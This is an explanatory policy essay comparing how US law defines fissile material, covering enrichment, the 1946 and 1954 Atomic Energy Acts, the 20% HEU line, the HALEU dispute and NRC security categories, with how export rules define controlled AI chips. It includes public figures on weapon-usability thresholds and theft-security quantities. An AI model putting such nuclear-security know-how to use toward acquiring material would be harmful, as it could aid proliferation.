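# Defining fissile material and defining AI chips: isotopes, performance thresholds and state control

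## Fissile material, AI chips and the means of controlling them

Fissile material is the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in a reactor or in a bomb. AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large artificial intelligence models. The United States controls both, so it has to define them. A laboratory can measure whether a sample of uranium has been enriched, whereas an exporter has to calculate a figure from a chip's specifications and compare it with a threshold set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce. BIS can change the threshold or the calculation by publishing a new rule. It did so in 2023, when *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, replaced one set of control paragraphs with a simpler one.

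Writers on AI policy have compared AI chips to fissile material before. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes an appendix on "The Compute-Uranium Analogy" ("compute" is short for computing power). How far the analogy holds depends on the details of both definitions, and understanding those takes a little physics and chip engineering.

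### Isotopes, chain reactions and enrichment

The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is. Uranium has 92 and plutonium has 94. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. The number in an isotope's name is its total of protons and neutrons, so uranium-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 has 146. Isotopes of an element differ in mass but have almost the same chemistry, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Their nuclei can also behave very differently. The U.S. Department of Energy gives the example of carbon-12, which never decays, and carbon-14, which decays by half in about 5,730 years.

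The isotope determines whether uranium can sustain a chain reaction. A nucleus that absorbs a neutron gains energy, and it splits if the gain exceeds a critical amount. According to *Fissionable material*, a glossary entry by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), even a slow neutron provides enough energy to split uranium-235, but uranium-238 needs a fast neutron, whose kinetic energy makes up the shortfall.

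Each split, or fission, releases energy and one or more new neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If an average of one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, the reaction runs steadily, as in a reactor. If two do, the number of fissions doubles with every generation, and the eightieth generation alone splits 2^80 nuclei, about as many as half a kilogram of uranium contains. In pure uranium-238, the chain reaction stops because neutrons lose speed as they collide and soon have too little energy to split more nuclei.

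Physicists call an isotope fissile if slow neutrons can split it. The three main ones, according to the NRC's *Fissile material*, are uranium-233, uranium-235 and plutonium-239. "Fissionable" is now the broader term and also includes uranium-238. People used the two words as synonyms in earlier decades, and "fissionable material" in the American statute of 1946 covers roughly what physicists now call fissile.

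Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors make it when uranium absorbs neutrons, and chemists then extract it from the spent fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) explains that the extraction needs heavy shielding but can be done with established chemical methods, because plutonium and uranium are different elements. It also argues that plutonium of any isotopic mix can be used in a weapon.

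Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is hard to separate chemically because it reacts with other substances in almost exactly the same way. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, and the word also refers to the share itself. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), commercial plants in the United States enrich uranium by turning it into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges. Uranium-238 is about 1% heavier, so it drifts towards the outer wall. One centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so operators link many of them into cascades. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is typically enriched to 90% or more.

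As a number, enrichment is simply a ratio:

enrichment (%) = 100 × (atoms of uranium-235) / (all uranium atoms)

Natural uranium comes to 0.720% on this count, or 0.711% by weight, since the atoms of uranium-235 are slightly lighter.

An inspector can measure a uranium sample's enrichment without breaking it open. Each gram of uranium-235 emits about 43,000 gamma rays per second at a characteristic energy of 185.7 thousand electronvolts. Smith's *The Measurement of Uranium Enrichment* describes the usual method, in which a detector counts the rays at that energy through a narrow channel. Uranium absorbs its own radiation so strongly that in the solid metal less than 0.1% of the count comes from deeper than 0.26 centimetres. The detector therefore measures the same amount of uranium whether the block is a centimetre thick or a metre, and the count rises in proportion to the enrichment. Two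 reference samples are enough to calibrate the instrument. A permanent meter at the Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio measured the plant's output with a relative accuracy of 0.25%, and portable versions run on batteries.

The method measures only the surface, so the result holds for a whole item only if the material is uniform. It also gives a share, not a quantity, so an NRC guide pairs it with a separate assay of how much uranium is present. The IAEA does this kind of checking internationally. Its laboratory near Vienna receives about 600 samples of nuclear material a year, according to the agency's *Revealing Facts Through Science for Nuclear Verification*, and its staff compare the weights and isotopic compositions they find with what each site's operators declared.

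### What an AI chip does

An AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers arranged in tables, or matrices. Training or running it mainly involves multiplying matrices, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* Each entry in the result needs its own multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another, so a machine can do thousands at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images for games, also suit this work. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end, data-centre-grade chips intended for AI, which is a fair description but too imprecise for export rules, which need quantities.

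The basic measure of an AI chip's performance is operations per second, where an operation is one multiplication or one addition. In 2017 Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, introduced units for matrix arithmetic called tensor cores. At each tick of the chip's clock, the first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 operations. A chip with 500 of these cores and a clock running at a billion ticks per second would perform 64 trillion operations per second. This peak figure assumes that every unit is busy at every tick, and real programs fall short of it.

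Bit length is the number of binary digits in which a chip holds each number. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits. Much AI work can be done with 16, 8 or even 4, and shorter numbers take less memory and circuitry, so a chip can do many more operations per second on them. A chip therefore has several speeds, and a speed means little without its bit length. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of Nvidia's progress, for mixing 16-bit and 4-bit figures, which gives nearly double the rate that they find. Newer chips can also speed up the arithmetic when at least two of every four entries in a matrix are zero, which gives another, higher speed for the same chip. US rules multiply speed by bit length to get a single score, total processing performance (TPP).

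The die is the piece of silicon in a chip, and its area, in square millimetres, limits how much circuitry fits on it. The equipment that prints circuits can cover only a field of limited size. Chip designs have grown close to that limit, and Nvidia has joined several dies into one processor since its Blackwell generation of 2024. Area is useful to regulators because performance divided by area helps distinguish a chip that is fast because its technology is advanced from one that is fast because it is big.

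Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the processor and its external memory. A large model does not fit on the processor die, so separate memory chips store its numbers and send them to the processor as needed. Suppose a model fills 100 gigabytes, the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, and the chip must read the whole model once to produce each new word of an answer to a single user. The chip can then produce at most 40 words per second, however fast its arithmetic is.

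Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Large-scale training often takes thousands of chips that exchange results throughout a single job. A chip with slow links may still be fast on its own, but it is harder to combine with others into a large machine. Sastry and colleagues therefore list physical limits on chip-to-chip networking among the possible ways to enforce a cap on computing power.

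### Ownership, licensing and allocation

A definition identifies a class of items, and the state decides separately how to control them. Under ownership, the state holds legal title to everything in the class, and anyone else who has any of it has it on loan. Under licensing, private parties own the items but need permission for each transfer. Under either system, the state can also allocate the items by deciding what quantity each user or country may have.

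After 1946, US law made the government the owner of fissionable material and had it allocate the material among approved users. Ordinary uranium and thorium were controlled through licensing. US rules now control AI chips through licensing too, and ration them to some extent through licence conditions.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the United States. A private researcher who lawfully produced some received compensation and might keep the material on the premises, but "no person shall have any title" to it. The Commission lent material for research, medicine and licensed uses, in amounts too small for any applicant to build a bomb. Each year, the President set how much the Commission's plants would produce. Ordinary uranium could be privately owned, but once it was mined, its owner needed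 a licence to transfer more than a trivial quantity.

Controlled chips belong to whoever bought them, not to BIS, which controls them by granting or refusing licenses. It can change its licensing policy without changing which chips are controlled. In January 2026 it stopped presuming denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing applications case by case, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reported in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. One condition printed in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount that customers in the United States receive.

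A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends licensing from chip shipments to remote use. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence when they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This requirement applies only above that total, where BIS decides on each application rather than setting a quota. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

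As this extension shows, licensing gives a state a weaker basis for controlling use than ownership does. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), says the new rule appears to expand the agency's authority. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, owned the material it lent. Applicants had to disclose how they would use it, and the Act directed the Commission to recall it from anyone who used it for something else.

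### Four questions for a control definition

How good a definition has to be depends on what the state wants to do with it. If the state owns everything in a class, moving the boundary of that class changes who owns what. If it licenses exports, exporters need to know before shipping whether the definition covers their product. If it rations something, it needs a unit to count it in. The regulations, as shown in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints trade rules, already required applicants for chip licences to add up the TPP of every chip in an order. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". Four questions test both that claim and the nuclear definition.

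1. Can an inspector check membership on the object itself? The alternatives are to trust the maker's data sheet or to form a view of what the owner intends.
2. Can a maker leave the class while keeping the use that matters? For uranium and plutonium that use is a weapon; for chips it is the training and running of large AI models.
3. Does the boundary stay put as technology advances? If it does not, someone has to decide when to move it, and by how much.
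4. Can quantities be added up meaningfully? A total is useful for rationing only if two holders with the same total can do about the same things with what they have.

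## How US law defines fissionable material

The U.S. Congress defined fissionable material in one sentence, section 5(a)(1) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It has five parts:

1. plutonium;
2. "uranium enriched in the isotope 235";
3. any other material that, by the Atomic Energy Commission's own finding, could release "substantial quantities of energy through nuclear chain reaction";
4. "any material artificially enriched by any of the foregoing";
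5. an exception for "source materials", which are mainly ordinary uranium and thorium.

*The McMahon Act*, a National Academies appendix named after the senator who sponsored the law, gives "1946 definitions" that Congress did not enact. They list "uranium 235" instead of enriched uranium, refer to fission instead of a chain reaction, and have no exception for source materials. They also count ore containing beryllium, a light metal, as a source material. The wording probably comes from an earlier version of the bill. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (Udell, 1976) compiles the statutes as Congress passed them, so it is a better source for quoting the definition. The unenacted wording is still useful for showing what difference the final wording made.

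### From plutonium to mixtures

Congress named plutonium without specifying an isotope, a purity or a minimum amount. The definition therefore covers every isotope, including plutonium-238, which engineers use as a heat source in spacecraft. This broad rule suited plutonium because almost none occurs naturally, so there was no ordinary plutonium for Congress to leave privately owned.

Uranium needed a more precise definition because miners extract it in bulk and most of it is never used in bombs. Congress based the definition on the proportion of uranium-235. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, but none of that was fissionable material under the 1946 Act. If a plant raised the proportion even slightly, the whole product counted, including the uranium-238. The discarded phrase "uranium 235" would have left it unclear whether the 7 kilograms in each tonne of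 natural uranium counted.

Congress did not specify how much enrichment makes uranium "enriched". Federal agencies have since used uranium's natural composition as the threshold, so any enrichment counts. A Department of Energy rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) sets the threshold at 0.711% uranium-235 by weight, the natural share. An NRC transport rule, reprinted in USLegal's *Uranium*, defines enriched uranium as uranium with more uranium-235 than occurs naturally, and gives 0.711% only as an approximation.

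The 1946 Act let the Commission add other materials as a hedge against uncertainty. Congress admitted in the Act's opening section that "unknown factors" were involved and that it would have to revise the law from time to time. The Commission could add a material on its own authority after a single finding about physics, which the words "chain reaction" kept narrow. Fast neutrons can split uranium-238 and thorium, which might have qualified them under the discarded wording, but neither can sustain a chain reaction.

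The Commission needed the President's approval to add a source material, but not to add a fissionable one. Congress may have seen the first as a policy question and the second as a scientific one, but it gave no reason in the text.

The clause on artificially enriched material covers mixtures, such as thorium with a little plutonium added. Without the clause, the owner might argue that the mixture is neither plutonium nor enriched uranium but a new substance that the Act does not cover. The clause sets no minimum share, so on a literal reading a trace of plutonium is enough if a person added it. Ore that contains natural traces of plutonium is not "artificially" enriched.

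### Source material

Source material is the raw material of the nuclear industry. Congress defined it in 1946 as uranium, thorium and anything else that the Commission, with the President's approval, found "peculiarly essential" to producing fissionable material. Enriched uranium and plutonium are made from natural uranium, and uranium-233 is made from thorium.

Congress let the regulator set the concentration at which ore counts as source material. NRC's *Source Material* gives it as 0.05% by weight. The agency's rule on *Unimportant quantities of source material* (eCFR) also exempts mixtures containing less than 0.05% from licensing. Officials chose this number for convenience, unlike the 0.711% figure, which is the natural share of uranium-235 in uranium. Nothing physical changes at 0.05%.

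Read literally, the 1946 definitions contradict each other. Fissionable material excludes source material, which includes all uranium, so the exclusion would remove enriched uranium, one of the two materials that Congress named as fissionable. In the revised Act of 1954, Congress told readers to construe its intent "from the words or phrases used in the definitions", which is little help when the definitions themselves conflict.

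The agencies avoid this problem by checking enrichment first. The Department of Energy's rule defines source material as uranium or thorium "other than special nuclear material", the modern term for fissionable material. The NRC likewise excludes uranium enriched in uranium-235 from source material. Uranium with more than the natural share of uranium-235 therefore goes into the stricter class.

### The 1954 revision

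Congress rewrote the whole statute as the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which is still in force with amendments. The act replaced the term "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", which it defined as plutonium, uranium enriched in isotope 233 or 235, any other material the Commission added, and any material artificially enriched with any of these. The definition still excluded source material.

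Uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium, was the only new material on the list. The 1946 definition did not name it, so only a determination by the Commission could have included it. Natural uranium contains practically no uranium-233, so there is no natural share for enriched uranium to exceed. The NRC's current regulations, in the eCFR, list both uranium-233 itself and uranium enriched in it.

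Congress also moved the power to add materials into a section of its own, section 51, and changed the conditions for using it.

| Condition for adding a material | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finding about physics | It can release substantial energy through a chain reaction | It can release substantial "atomic energy" |
| Finding about policy | None | Adding it serves the common defence and security |
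| President | No role | Must assent in writing |
| Congress | No role | Receives the determination and has thirty days before it takes effect |

The physical test became looser. Congress defined atomic energy as energy released in "nuclear fission or nuclear transformation". The second term could cover fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers a hydrogen bomb, and perhaps ordinary radioactive decay. Congress may have dropped the term "fissionable material" because it would poorly describe a class that might one day include fusion fuel.

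The procedure became much stricter. The thirty days count only while Congress is in session, excluding days when either chamber is adjourned for more than three days. In 1954 the determination went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both chambers and could waive the wait by written resolution. Congress abolished that committee in 1977. *The Public Health and Welfare*, the U.S. Code title that contains the current text, records a 1994 amendment that replaced it with the energy committees of the House and the Senate. Section 51 does not let these committees veto an addition, so members who object have the thirty days to pass a law against it.

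Section 51 also lets the Commission add materials to the list, but only an Act of Congress can remove plutonium or enriched uranium. BIS, by contrast, can loosen or tighten its definition of a controlled chip by publishing a rule. Congress wrote the nuclear definition for a system in which the government owned all special nuclear material. It repealed the ownership clause in 1964 but kept the definition.

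The government has rarely, if ever, used its power to add materials. According to the NRC's *Special Nuclear Material*, last updated in July 2023, the agency "has not declared any other material" to be in the class. That statement covers only the NRC, which shares the functions of the old Atomic Energy Commission with the Department of Energy. The Atomic Energy Commission had the power for 28 years, until Congress abolished it in 1974, and might have used it. But neither the NRC's current definition nor the Department of Energy's 2012 definition names any material beyond plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium.

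The list is short, but other materials could be candidates. Neptunium-237, for example, builds up in reactor fuel and can sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons, so it would probably meet the physical criterion. Adding it to the list would still require action by an agency and the President, as well as a judgement about national defence.

### Why the core is hard to evade

The law classifies plutonium and enriched uranium by the nuclei of their atoms. Melting the metal, converting it to an oxide or a gas, machining it into another shape or relabeling its container does not change the nuclei. Changing the isotopic mix requires an enrichment plant, a reactor or different uranium to blend in.

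Producers also cannot avoid the definition by enriching uranium only slightly. The threshold is the natural share, so the law covers uranium enriched to 0.8% as well as uranium enriched to 90%. If it covered only uranium enriched above 5%, a producer could make large amounts at 4.9% and stay outside it.

An inspector can check all this on the material itself. The gamma-ray method that Smith describes works on the outside of an object. A laboratory with a small sample can use a mass spectrometer, which gives atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field. Lighter atoms curve more sharply, so the isotopes separate and the analyst can compare their amounts.

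Precision matters most near the natural share, where the legal class changes. At the natural share, the Portsmouth meter's relative accuracy of 0.25% would mean an error of about 0.002 percentage points, small enough to tell uranium at 0.711% from uranium at 0.72%. Getting there takes time, though. Radioactive decay is random, so a count of N gamma rays has a typical error of √N, or 1/√N as a fraction of the total. An error of 0.25% therefore requires 160,000 counts:

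1/√160,000 = 1/400 = 0.25%

Natural uranium emits the relevant gamma rays at less than a fifth of the rate of fuel enriched to 4%, so measuring it to the same precision takes more than five times as long, even before the analyst allows for background radiation and calibration errors. Longer measurements and good instruments can overcome this difficulty, and two laboratories that disagree about a sample can measure it again.

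Plutonium is simpler in this respect. Since every isotope of it counts, an analyst has only to show that the element is there.

### How the definition sorts particular materials

US law classes natural uranium as source material in any quantity. Ten thousand tonnes of it contain about 71 tonnes of uranium-235 but no special nuclear material, whereas a single gram of uranium enriched to 0.8% uranium-235 is special nuclear material. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to control uranium that someone has started to enrich, though it looks strange if the aim is to keep track of uranium-235.

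Depleted uranium is the uranium left after an enrichment plant has removed much of the uranium-235. An NRC definition in the eCFR classes it as source material in which uranium-235 makes up less than 0.711% of the uranium by weight. It would need more enrichment than natural uranium to be usable in a bomb, but a reactor can still turn it into plutonium, which is a reason to keep some control over it.

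Slightly enriched reactor fuel is special nuclear material, although nobody could make a bomb from it without enriching it further. The NRC's formula for assessing holdings of special nuclear material, also in the eCFR, has a separate line for uranium enriched to less than 1%. A count of atoms shows why including such weak material is reasonable. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. A plant that wasted no uranium-235 would have to remove 825 of the 993 to reach 4% enrichment, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, and another 167 to reach 90%, which is weapons-grade. By this crude measure, making reactor fuel is five-sixths of the work of making weapons-grade uranium.

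Spent fuel contains materials from several legal classes. It holds leftover uranium, plutonium that formed in the reactor, and intensely radioactive fragments of split nuclei, which Congress classed separately as byproduct material. The plutonium is special nuclear material as soon as it forms, although it cannot be used in a weapon until a reprocessing plant extracts it. According to the NRC, no commercial reprocessing plant in the United States had an NRC licence to operate in 2023.

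The difficulty of extraction does affect how closely a company must guard the fuel. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for certain quantities and kinds of special nuclear material* lifts some security requirements for material that is hard to separate from other radioactive substances and that delivers a dose of more than 1 gray per hour at one metre. A few hours at that distance would give an unshielded person a dose that usually kills within weeks, which deters thieves. As the fission fragments decay over the years, the fuel can eventually fall below that level and lose the exemption, but its plutonium remains special nuclear material throughout.

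The hardest case is enriched uranium that its owner dilutes until it is no longer enriched. Engineers call this down-blending. The share of uranium-235 in a blend is a weighted average,

share = (m₁e₁ + m₂e₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two batches and e₁ and e₂ are their enrichments. Natural uranium will not do as the diluting batch. Adding material at 0.711% pulls the average towards 0.711% but never all the way down to it, so the blend would remain very slightly enriched. The owner needs depleted uranium. Suppose that it contains 0.2% uranium-235 and that the owner starts with 1 kilogram enriched to 90%. The mass m that brings the blend down to the natural share satisfies

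90 + 0.2m = 0.711 × (1 + m)

which gives about 175 kilograms.

Neither Act mentions this case, but the agencies' definitions imply that the blend is source material, because it is not enriched above 0.711%. In 1954, Congress repeated the exception for source material in the clause on mixtures. That seems to rule out the argument that the blend remains special nuclear material because the owner "artificially enriched" the depleted uranium by adding special nuclear material to it.

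The owner is then free of the stricter rules and has 176 kilograms of uranium that is no better for making a bomb than uranium from a mine. It still contains all the original uranium-235, but enriching it back to 90% would require an enrichment plant and about as much separation as starting from natural uranium. Companies that dilute weapons uranium for sale therefore tend to stop at a few per cent, where the product is valuable as reactor fuel and is still special nuclear material. Diluting it to the natural share removes it from that class by destroying the property for which Congress controlled it.

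## Thresholds and judgement inside nuclear law

Uranium enriched to 0.8% and uranium enriched to 90% are both special nuclear material, but regulators divide this class into grades by enrichment and quantity, and the grade determines how strictly an owner must protect the material. The outer boundary of the class is based on the natural composition of uranium. Officials chose the boundaries between grades, partly for reasons of cost and diplomacy, and specialists now disagree about whether the most important one is in the right place.

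### Where the 20% line came from

Regulators call uranium highly enriched (HEU) if it contains 20% or more uranium-235, and low-enriched (LEU) if it contains less than 20% but more than natural uranium does. The IAEA treats HEU as directly usable in a weapon and LEU as material that a state would first have to enrich further.

In 1954 the United States was preparing to export small research reactors under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Higher enrichment makes a research reactor more compact and more useful, so the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the highest figure that would not help a buyer make a bomb. Lawrence Hafstad, a senior official there, proposed an answer, which appears in IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability of High-Assay* (2025), a post by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of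 arms-control experts. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory had advised that uranium enriched to 10% was unsuitable for any practical weapon. Hafstad recommended exporting nothing above 20%. Between 10% and 20%, he recommended a limit on the total that any one country could hold:

kilograms of uranium = 2 / C^1.7

where C is the enrichment as a fraction. The limit comes to 100 kilograms at 10%, about 50 at 15% and 31 at 20%.

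Hafstad evidently thought that uranium became dangerous somewhere above 10%, in sufficient quantity, and that exporters should stop altogether at 20%. His formula changes smoothly across 20%, giving 31.1 kilograms at 19.9% and, if extended past that limit, 30.6 kilograms at 20.1%.

The 20% threshold outlasted the formula. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) trace how this happened in an article in *Science*. The Commission allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20% partly because it worried about the cost of reactors that ran on less enriched fuel. After a new study in the mid-1960s, it wrote domestic security rules that exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20%, and the NRC adopted the same threshold in a 1979 rule on guarding nuclear material. The reasons remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that research reactors held too little of the material to matter, and that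 the industry representatives who advised the Commission expected a future of plutonium-fuelled reactors, which would have made 15% uranium seem a minor problem.

Governments did not always respect the 20% enrichment limit. According to IPFM, the United States and the Soviet Union won allies during the Cold War by exporting research reactors with fuel enriched above 90% to about forty countries that had no nuclear weapons. The limit applied again to new reactor exports after India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

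Published figures show no sudden change in the uranium itself at the legal threshold. Uranium enriched to less than about 6% cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Above that level, the amount needed for a weapon falls as enrichment rises, from an impractically large mass to a manageable one. The work of enrichment also changes gradually. By the rough atom count used earlier for reactor fuel, a plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium removes about 965 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 20% and only 27 more to reach 90%. Most of the work is done well before 20%, where the legal category changes.

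### The dispute over high-assay fuel

For decades the 20% line caused little trouble because few people used uranium enriched to just below it. Many designers of new reactors now want to use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), and most of them favour an enrichment of 19.75%. Sources also disagree about where the HALEU range begins. Kemp and colleagues start it at 10%, whereas *How robust is HALEU from a nonproliferation perspective?* (Prasad, 2024) starts it at 5%.

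The quantities are also new. The US government is funding more than ten reactor concepts whose cores would hold several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU. Congress appropriated $700 million for civilian supplies in 2022 and has since added $2.72 billion to subsidize production of low-enriched uranium, including HALEU.

Kemp and colleagues argue that the practical minimum enrichment for a weapon is about 12%, well below the legal threshold. They estimate that several hundred to about 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75% could produce an explosion as large as Hiroshima's, so a single reactor might hold enough. They want the weapons laboratories to reassess the question and an independent body to check the result. In the meantime, they would keep power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12% enrichment, or guard larger quantities of more highly enriched fuel as strictly as HEU.

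The estimate comes from a simple published formula with approximate constants, because their exact values are secret. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, object that the formula was never meant for uranium of such low enrichment. They also object to the article's use of J. Carson Mark, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos for decades. Mark told Congress in 1984 that a weapon was imaginable "on paper" down to 10% enrichment, but he stressed that the penalties would be severe. He also warned against "blind black and white categorisation", which applies equally to a new 12% threshold and the old 20% one.

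Cosgrove and Read's better argument concerns the effect of a strict limit on reactors. Fast reactors need either uranium enriched above 12% or plutonium, so the limit could push designers towards plutonium, which is already known to work in bombs. Some of the smallest reactors would not run at all. Kemp and colleagues call the economic consequences of a lower threshold modest, but according to Cosgrove and Read the source they cite is a workshop on very small reactors, which is weak evidence about other kinds. The objection is stronger against a ban on higher enrichments than against tighter guarding, which would make such reactors more expensive but not impossible.

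The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, answered in an open letter that research reactors have used HALEU for over 60 years with no sign of attempted diversion. That record is reassuring about research reactors, but it does not show what would happen with reactors whose cores hold tonnes of HALEU. The letter also wrongly attributes to the article the view that any uranium able to sustain an explosive chain reaction is weapons-usable. The article puts the threshold for such a reaction at about 6% enrichment and the practical limit for weapons at twice that. The society argues more convincingly that countries set the current categories together through the IAEA, and that the United States should not redraw them alone.

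In their replies, Cosgrove and Read treat the 20% maximum as a compromise between risk and benefit, and the American Nuclear Society treats it as an international agreement. Both are reasonable ways to defend a threshold, but neither presents 20% as a fact about uranium.

Everyone involved accepts that people with access to classified information should re-examine the question. Hruby (2025), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, announced that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, was about to commission a report from the National Academies. She listed reactor type, fuel form and quantity as relevant factors alongside enrichment. No public result seems to have appeared, and she warned that most reports of this kind are classified.

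The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposes, among many other changes, new rules for Category II, the middle of three security grades and the highest that HALEU can reach. The existing rules date from 1979. After the attacks of September 2001, the Commission ordered extra protection at fuel plants in Categories I and III, but Category II never got comparable orders because no fuel plant was then in it. The proposal would require owners to detect theft promptly, a stricter standard than the present "early" detection, and to delay anyone trying to steal material in bulk. The Commission could then add or remove measures at each site according to its risk.

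*US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), a statement by the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticizes most of the proposal but calls this part a bright spot. It takes the change as an admission that HALEU is more dangerous than officials had assumed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead says it wants to close a regulatory gap and help new reactors get built. The proposal would strengthen the protection of Category II material without moving HALEU into Category I. Comments closed in July 2026, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final rule.

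### How much material is enough

Security rules need quantities as well as enrichments. The NRC's basic unit is the formula quantity, which puts a site in Category I and obliges the owner to prevent theft, with armed guards if necessary. A site has a formula quantity if it holds 5,000 grams or more by this count:

grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

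Uranium-235 counts only if it is in uranium enriched to 20% or more.

Suppose a laboratory has 4 kilograms of uranium enriched to 50%, which contain 2,000 grams of uranium-235, and 1,100 grams of plutonium. The total is

2,000 + 2.5 × 1,100 = 4,750 grams

and the laboratory stays just below Category I. Another 100 grams of plutonium would bring it to exactly 5,000. A tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75% would add nothing, although it contains almost 200 kilograms of uranium-235.

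The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It includes an allowance for material a state would lose in processing.

| Material | NRC formula quantity | IAEA significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium at 20% or above | 5 kg | 25 kg |
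| Uranium-235 in uranium below 20% | No amount qualifies | 75 kg |

The NRC tries to prevent theft, and because a thief might collect material in several places, it has reason to act well before anyone has enough for a bomb. The IAEA tries to detect diversion by governments and uses its unit to plan inspections. Neither figure is a precise measure of how much material a weapon needs.

The weights also reflect some judgement. In the formula quantity, a gram of plutonium counts as much as 2.5 grams of uranium-235. The NRC's formula for the lower limit of Category II gives plutonium a weight of 2, and the IAEA's figures imply 25/8, or about 3.1. Plutonium's physical properties are the same in all three calculations, but the officials who wrote them chose different weights.

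The 20% line has a large effect on these sums. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium enriched to exactly 20% contains 5 kilograms of uranium-235, which puts it in Category I. At 19.75%, the same amount would contain 4.94 kilograms of uranium-235 and fall two grades to Category III, because uranium between 10% and 20% enters Category II only at 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Under the IAEA's figures, the same change cuts the number of significant quantities in a stockpile to about a third.

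*Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) proposes protecting HALEU much like Category I material once it contains about 20 kilograms of uranium-235, or roughly 100 kilograms of uranium at 19.75% enrichment. Highly enriched uranium currently reaches Category I at 5 kilograms of uranium-235, while HALEU does not reach it at any quantity. The proposal would reduce that difference to a factor of four.

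The formula is also coarse above the threshold. It gives the same total for 25 kilograms of uranium at 20% enrichment and 5.6 kilograms at 90%, although the second would be far easier to use. A sliding scale like Hafstad's would follow the physics more closely, but regulators may prefer a few grades because guards and inspectors have to work with them every day.

### Isotopes that strain the categories

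The NRC and the IAEA treat plutonium-238, the isotope used to heat spacecraft, differently. It gives off about half a kilowatt of heat per kilogram, which makes it very unattractive for weapons. The NRC's formula still gives each gram the full plutonium weight of 2.5, while the IAEA lets states exempt plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238.

That exemption depends on a chosen threshold, and radioactive decay alone can bring material below it. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of about 88 years, compared with 24,000 for plutonium-239. If a heat source starts out as 83% plutonium-238 and the rest is plutonium-239, the plutonium-238 share falls to 80% after about 25 years, and the source then no longer qualifies for the exemption. An inspector can calculate that date in advance.

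Both agencies treat a gram of uranium-233 like a gram of plutonium. The NRC's formula ignores uranium-235 in uranium enriched below 20%, but it has no such cut-off for uranium-233, so even a very dilute mixture counts in full. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed a cut-off in 1998. They judged that uranium with 12% uranium-233 was about as usable as uranium with 20% uranium-235. For a mixture of the two, they suggested adding the share of uranium-233 to 0.6 times the share of uranium-235 and comparing the total with 12%. The factor 0.6 is 12 divided by 20, so the proposal extends the existing 20% threshold to uranium-233 and keeps whatever was arbitrary about it.

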